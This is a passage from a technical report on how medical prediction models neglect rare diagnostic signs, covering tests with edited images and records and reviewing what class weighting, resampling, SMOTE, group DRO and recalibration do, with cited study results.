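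Counting changed predictions works for a strong shortcut but could miss the partial effect of a neglected feature. For example, if the feature raises a model's predicted probability of a disease from 0.2% to 20%, the model has responded strongly, but with a threshold of 50% its answer stays the same.

A bigger problem for rare features is that edits often fail. When Xing and colleagues added or removed effusion itself, six outside classifiers detected the intended change in 32% to 47% of images, depending on the classifier. If the model under test doesn't respond to an edited image, the edit may have failed. An older editing method reached 63% to 77%, but only after extra training that rewarded it when other classifiers detected the change. It may therefore have learned to make marks that affect classifiers more than doctors.

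*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that adds a finding to a real X-ray from a written description. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings that the researchers kept, the radiologists could see the requested finding in 89% to 99% of images. The researchers dropped two other findings, emphysema and lung nodules, because those edits succeeded less often.

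They then added each finding to normal X-rays and tested four published models. All four changed their predictions for findings other than the one requested. In Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. But for most findings other than an enlarged heart, the editing program also made the heart look enlarged in 35% to 50% of images, so a higher score for an enlarged heart may have been correct. To test whether a model neglects a finding, a team would look at the model's score for that finding after adding it, using only images in which a doctor can see that finding and no other new one.

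### Objections to edited cases

An edited image may look unnatural, and the model may respond to traces of editing instead of the clue. The best safeguard is a placebo edit, in which the same program adds a harmless mark of similar size in the same place. The team then subtracts the placebo's effect from the clue's effect. Doctors should also rate the realism of real and edited images in random order, without knowing which is which. Cooke and colleagues included no real images in their reader study and concede that this may have made the realism scores too favourable. If real conflicting cases give similar results to the edited ones, traces of editing probably don't explain the model's response.

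How much a feature should change the model's answer depends on what else is in the record. In the gradient starvation example, an abnormal blood result already proves disease B, so adding the skin sign should change nothing. The team has to add the sign to patients with a normal blood result, where it should change the answer completely. When a finding usually occurs with others, the team can test it alone and then together with them. The first test measures the model's reliance on the finding, and the second is closer to what would happen with real patients. Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed several suspicious features from a text at once, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered.

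Statistical adjustment for correlated features can make a rare clue harder to detect. The method of Rane and colleagues divides the variation in a network's activity among named features and assigns any shared variation to the feature that contributes most. This kept false alarms low in their tests. In a network trained without the lens artefact, the artefact's share stayed below 1% even when it was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test data. But if a rare clue overlaps with a frequent pattern, the method would assign the shared variation to the pattern. Because the rare clue also explains little variation overall, the method could easily miss it even if the network uses it.

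Removing a feature is also different from recording its absence, because a note that doesn't mention the clue may mean that nobody looked for it. In the 10,000-patient example, going from "not examined" to "present" multiplies the odds of B by 495, a log-odds shift of 6.2, while going from "absent" to "present" should produce a shift of 6.9. The difference is small here because the clue's absence is weak evidence, but it would be large for a sign that nearly every B patient has. The team should therefore state the clue's status explicitly in both versions of the record. It should also judge the model's answer by the edited record, not by the patient's real diagnosis. Deleting the clue from a B patient's record lowers the correct probability of B, even though the patient still has the disease.

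Experts can't list a sign they haven't thought of, which is the hardest objection to answer. In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes features as short rules that a program can check. But the search uses 5,000 examples, so a feature found in one in a thousand would appear in about five of them and could easily fail the later statistical tests.

Another approach is to search for a change to the input that alters the model's answer. In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, the researchers wrote PNEUMONIA in a corner of all the abnormal X-rays. When their program edited normal X-rays to make the model call them abnormal, it changed only that corner. This search can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but it can't reveal a sign that the model ignores, because changing it doesn't alter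 the answer. To find neglected signs, the team still depends on expert review of the model's errors, perhaps aided by slice discovery.

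## What do reweighting and resampling change?

The usual response to imbalanced data is to give the rare class more influence on training. This makes a model predict the rare disease more often. It does not change how common a sign is among patients with that disease, so the model may still neglect a sign nearly as much as before.

### Weights, copies and synthetic cases

With class weights, each case's loss counts in proportion to the rarity of its class. Khakzar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features*, give a common version for N₊ cases with a disease and N₋ without it:

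weight of a case with the disease = N₋/(N₊ + N₋)

weight of a case without it = N₊/(N₊ + N₋)

In the 10,000-patient example, the weights are 0.99 for disease B and 0.01 for disease A. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a real model with similarly extreme weights of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else.

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Random undersampling would keep all 100 B patients and a random 100 of the 9,900 A patients. Random oversampling would draw B patients repeatedly until there were 9,900 of them. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new B patients by interpolation. It takes a real B patient x, picks one of the most similar B patients x′ (usually from the nearest five), and computes

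new case = x + u(x′ − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

Logit adjustment leaves the data alone and corrects the model's score for each class y by the class's share π_y:

adjusted score = score − τ log π_y

τ controls the strength of the adjustment, and τ = 1 cancels the base rates. Engineers can also add log π_y to the scores during training and leave it out afterwards, so the model learns scores that exclude the base rates.

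For a model that can represent the example exactly, full balancing has a simple effect.

| | Probability of B with the clue | Probability of B without the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 83% | 0.5% |
| A and B balanced | 99.8% | 33% |

In both rows, the log odds differ by 6.9 between patients with and without the clue, so the clue has the same weight in both models. Balancing only added log 99, about 4.6, to every patient's log odds. After balancing, the average predicted probability of B is 34%, although 1% of the patients have it.

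If a penalty was shrinking the clue's weight, balancing reduces the shrinkage. The clue's prevalence rises from 0.6% to 25%, because half of the B patients have it, and ridge regression keeps 95% of its weight instead of 37% (with γ = 100, as before). But the extra carriers are copies of the same 60 patients, so the true weight remains just as uncertain. Balancing also makes a rare sign of the common disease rarer. If 100 A patients and no B patients have some sign, its prevalence falls from 1% to 0.5%.

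Undersampling can remove every A patient who has the clue. Only ten of the 9,900 A patients have it, and a random sample of 100 will include none of those ten about 90% of the time. The clue then seems to rule out A, and an unpenalised model keeps increasing its weight as training continues.

### A rare subtype keeps its share of the class

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report that 24,267 of the 162,770 celebrity photographs used for training show blond people, and 1,387 of those show men. Balancing the blond and non-blond classes does not change the proportion of men among the blond people.

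| Training data | Blond men among all pictures | Blond men among blond people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Blond and not blond balanced | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| All four combinations of hair colour and sex balanced | 25% | 50% |

Balancing the classes triples the influence of both blond men and blond women on training, but the women still outnumber the men by 16 to 1. A network that recognises blond hair by features typical of women therefore still classifies about 94% of the blond class correctly.

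SMOTE can mix a small subtype with other forms of the disease. If only three B patients have the subtype, each has at most two neighbours who share it, so at least three of their five nearest neighbours have another form. Most of the synthetic cases made from these patients therefore combine the subtype with another form. Interpolation can also turn a yes-or-no sign into a fraction, such as 0.4 for a skin lesion, unless the program rounds the value.

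### Effects on learned features

Khakzar and colleagues examined the internals of networks trained on the NIH collection of chest X-rays using ordinary log loss, class weights, or one of two versions of focal loss. Focal loss multiplies each case's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With γ = 2, a case keeps 1% of its normal loss if p is 90%, and 81% if p is 10%. Focal loss can therefore emphasise a neglected subtype that nobody has labelled, though it also emphasises mislabelled cases.

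AUROC and average precision were almost the same for all the losses, but the networks differed internally. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise many findings, an average of 328 channels (the feature detectors in a layer) responded strongly inside the box a radiologist had drawn around the abnormality. The average was 441 with class weights and 570 with plain focal loss. In a smaller network, it rose only from 141 to 157 with class weights and to 143 with plain focal loss.

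Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the weighted networks found more cases because they had learned meaningful features, not just because they were more likely to label any X-ray abnormal. This seems too strong, because the weighted networks also responded more outside the boxes and their predicted probabilities were higher overall, as a simple shift towards "abnormal" would produce. The study also counts what the networks encode, which can differ from what they rely on, and it does not separate rare signs from common ones.

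In *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025) call a model's reliance on features that are informative about only some of the classes "class-feature bias". Their remedy penalizes the difference between the average losses of the two classes and gives more weight to the class with the higher loss. They tested it on five small medical data sets, using the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

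| Data set | Test cases | Ordinary training | Class weights | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, from interviews | 47 | failed | 0.483 | 0.627 |
| Depression, from speech | 27 | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.782 |
| Dementia, from speech | 45 | 0.493 | 0.489 | 0.530 |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.833 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 400 | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.682 |

Class weights helped on three data sets and made almost no difference on the other two. The new method scored highest on all five, but there were so few test cases that most of the differences could be due to chance.

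The explanation is less convincing than the scores. Zuo and colleagues inferred the bias from unequal losses and never measured which features their models used. Their formal definition can't apply to two classes, because evidence that doesn't change the probability of one class can't change the probability of the other. Unequal losses also don't prove that a model is faulty. After balancing, the correct model of the 10,000 patients has an average loss of 0.55 on B patients and 0.41 on A patients. A penalty on that difference could make a model rely less on signs that are decisive when present but weak evidence when absent, as many of the signs doctors value most are.

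### Why weights can wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks classified as dogs. Over the course of 1,000 passes through the data, this effect disappeared. It also disappeared when 5% of the training pictures had wrong labels.

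The cause is that a large network can get every training case right. For a case that is already right with a high score s, the weighted log loss is approximately

w e^(−s) = e^(−(s − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by log 256, about 5.5. The network can keep reducing its loss by making all its scores larger, and an offset of 5.5 matters less as they grow. Eventually, the position of the boundary depends on the training cases nearest to it and hardly at all on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later worked out the theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), such work suggests that weights still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps.

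In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a ridge-type penalty restored some of the effect of class weights because it keeps the scores from growing. Dropout did not restore the effect; it switches off random units during training but doesn't limit the scores. The effect of a class weight therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, an unrelated setting. Undersampling kept its effect because it removes cases and so can move the boundary.

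In practice, weights often keep their effect because engineers stop training early. The effect of the more extreme weights on the language model BERT took over 100 passes through the training data to disappear, but engineers usually adapt BERT to a new task in three or four. Weights also keep their effect when no model can fit every case. In the 10,000-patient table, identical records carry different diagnoses, so the weights change the model's answer however long it trains. X-rays, by contrast, are nearly all different, so a large network can memorise each one.

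### Training for the worst group

Methods that target groups deal with the share that a subtype has within its class. A group is usually a combination of a label and another attribute, such as blond men. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that currently does worst:

minimise over the parameters: max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss of the cases in g

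where n_g is the number of cases in the group. In practice, the program gives each group a weight and raises it while the group's loss is high.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training to reduce the worst group's loss fails on its own in a large network. Once the network fits all its training cases, every group's training loss is close to zero, so there is little left to reduce. With a strong penalty on the weights or early stopping, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks.

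Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simple balancing would do as well. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table shows accuracy for the worst group on the same four tasks as for last-layer retraining.

| Training method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
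| Undersampling by class | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighting by class | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Undersampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Undersampling by class did worse than ordinary training on average, probably because a random cut can remove most of a small group. Undersampling by group did best on the birds, even though it used only 224 of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 from each group. The networks were pretrained, which must have helped. Group DRO was clearly the best method only on the sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that strict balancing is too drastic there, because the misleading words occur in only a small part of the data.

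Ordinary training also did much better on hair colour than the 46.9% it reached in the last-layer experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, probably because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by accuracy on the worst group. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 points (undersampling by group) and 24 points (undersampling by class). So even methods that train without group labels need them in the validation set.

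That is still the usual practice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method it compares by worst-group accuracy, and *ProME* (2026), which infers groups for training, still uses true group labels for selection. The newest comparison, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), adapts large pretrained models for tabular data. Its worst-group accuracy over five benchmarks averaged 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with true ones, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with true groups. With three runs per method, the 0.8-point lead over group DRO means little, but it is encouraging that using estimated groups lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. In another test, performance fell, apparently because the estimated groups did not match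 the ones that mattered.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) notes that group DRO typically lowers average accuracy while improving robustness for the worst group, since it may give too much weight to small, noisy groups. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard robust training lowered the average group loss but cut F1 scores by 1.4 and 2.1 points. Group DRO also assumes that each group will look the same in use as it did in training. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group, most of the methods it compared became notably less accurate on the worst group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which exact balance between groups was not optimal.

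For a rare clue, the choice of attribute used to form the groups is critical. Suppose a hospital wants a model to use such a clue to distinguish disease A from disease B. If it forms four groups by disease and presence of the clue, then gives them equal weight, A and B count equally among patients with the clue. Balancing has then removed the association between the clue and the disease that the hospital wanted the model to use.

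The attribute to balance should be the competing frequent pattern. If the hospital balances the two diseases against the set of ordinary symptoms from the testing example, those symptoms stop being informative and the clue keeps its likelihood ratio of 495. This is desirable if the pattern is a shortcut, but if it is a valid sign, as in that example, the model loses real information. After correction for the base rate, the model would give every patient without the clue a 0.5% probability of B, although the correct probability is 0.17% for those with the symptoms and 3.4% for those without them.

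### The case against correction in risk models

Some statisticians who build clinical risk models object to any class balancing. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compares logistic regressions fitted to the original data with ones fitted after undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. The models used three features to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, and the data covered 3,369 premenopausal patients, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour.

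AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 every time. But after correction, the predicted log odds were too high by 1.3 to 1.5, close to the 1.4 that balancing should add at this prevalence. When such a model gives patients a 50% risk, only about 20% of them have cancer. If doctors referred everyone above a threshold of 30% or more, the corrected models would do more harm than good by the study's measure, which weighs unnecessary referrals against cancers found.

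The corrected models did find more cancers at the usual threshold of 50%. Their sensitivity was 69% to 75%, compared with about 30% for the original models. Lowering the original models' threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data, had a similar effect. Likewise, in the 10,000-patient example, answering B when its predicted probability is above 50% after balancing selects the same patients as answering B when it is above 1% before balancing.

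In simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of features and prevalence, correcting for class imbalance never raised median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when the outcome was rare, because a training set with 25 cases of the disease shrinks to about 50 patients.

### Recalibration and later studies

An obvious reply is to correct the probabilities afterwards. If the engineer knows the real prevalence π, and has balanced the classes equally, the correction is

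corrected log odds = predicted log odds + log(π/(1 − π))

For π = 1%, this subtracts 4.6 and turns 99.8% and 33% back into 83% and 0.5%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues removed nearly all of the average error by estimating the constant from the original training data. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction formula of this kind and reports that it generally improved the predictions.

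Adding a constant can't fix every error. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) tested six algorithms in 18 simulated settings. Recalibration fixed the average risk, but predictions that were too extreme stayed too extreme. When 2% of patients had the outcome, the imbalance corrections improved discrimination for support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests, but worsened it for XGBoost and two algorithms with built-in balancing. The case against these corrections is therefore strongest for logistic regression and weaker for some other models.

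Results on real patients are similar. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients and 15 combinations of data and model. The typical change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, and predicted probabilities generally became less accurate. Undersampling raised AUROC in only one of the 15 combinations, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, but the model's Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities) rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tried only equal class sizes and acknowledge that a milder correction might do less damage.

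If recalibration works, it may simply undo the imbalance correction. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* reports a Brier score of 0.180 for a logistic regression trained with SMOTE, 0.123 for that model after recalibration, and 0.122 for a logistic regression trained without SMOTE.

These studies don't settle how balancing affects a model's use of a rare sign. In both sets of simulations, the features were continuous measurements that mattered equally, and every patient had a value for each. AUROC over all patients would also barely change if a model made better use of a sign that few of them have. The studies do show that balancing the classes is a poor default for a risk model. This is compatible with the gains from balancing by group, which were measured by a network's performance on its worst group, not by its predicted probabilities.

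### More cases, generated cases or the feature itself

Of these remedies, only collecting more carriers adds information about a sign. To double the 60 carriers in the example, a hospital would need about 10,000 more randomly chosen patients, or only 60 more if it can search its archive for the clue. Doubling the carriers would narrow the 95% confidence interval for the probability of B given the clue from 72%–91% to about 76%–89%.

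Adding patients distorts the probabilities if the hospital selects them by diagnosis, but not if it selects them by a feature that the model can see. If it adds 60 carriers whatever their diagnosis, about 50 will have B and 10 will have A, so the estimated probability of B stays at 83%. If it adds 60 carriers who all have B, the estimate rises to 92%.

By the same reasoning, an alternative to class weights is to count every carrier ten times, regardless of disease. This leaves the correct probabilities unchanged but lowers the lasso's threshold for the clue from 1.68 to 0.19, well below the clue's effect of 0.83. It also amplifies any coincidences among the 60 carriers, so it suits signs that experts already consider reliable.

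Collecting more pictures of a scarce subtype should help, since accuracy on dolphins and mountains fell when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed most pictures of them from the training data. Collecting more data in the usual proportions is less efficient, because in Weiss's tests it left the errors more concentrated in rules that cover few training examples.

Generated cases can supplement real ones when those are scarce. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023) describe simulated data as useful for events that are impractical to record or have not happened yet, but they found far fewer studies of such data than of real rare events. SMOTE, the simplest generator, has performed poorly. In the tests by Andersen and colleagues, it lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73 for one diabetes model and from 0.73 to 0.62 for a model of cardiovascular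 death.

A better generator may still add marks that a network could learn to recognise, as the skin lesion network perhaps did with pasted patches. A generator also reproduces whatever link between sign and disease its designers gave it, so it can't show how strong the real link is. Synthetic cases can also make test results misleading. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* applied SMOTE to random data before splitting them into training and test sets. The models seemed to predict noise because the synthetic training cases contained information about the test cases.

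Supplying the feature explicitly takes the least data, if someone can record the sign reliably. The hospital can add it to the model's input as a separate column with little or no penalty, or pool it with true synonyms. It can also label the sign in training images, as the makers of the commercial X-ray model did with chest drains, although Seah and colleagues could not establish that the labels caused the model's good results. For language models, the closest equivalent is asking the model to list the evidence for and against each disease, which helped somewhat on MedEinst.

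A hospital that can't retrain its model can still correct the output by Bayes' rule:

corrected log odds = model's log odds + log(likelihood ratio of the sign)

If a model ignores the clue and gives every patient a 1% probability of B, adding the log of the likelihood ratio (log 495, or 6.2) to the log-odds for a patient with the clue produces the correct 83%. The likelihood ratio can come from a small targeted sample or from published studies. The correction is valid only if the model ignores the clue and the clue is unrelated, within each disease, to the features the model uses. Otherwise it counts the same evidence twice, so the hospital should first use counterfactual pairs to measure how much the model relies on the clue.
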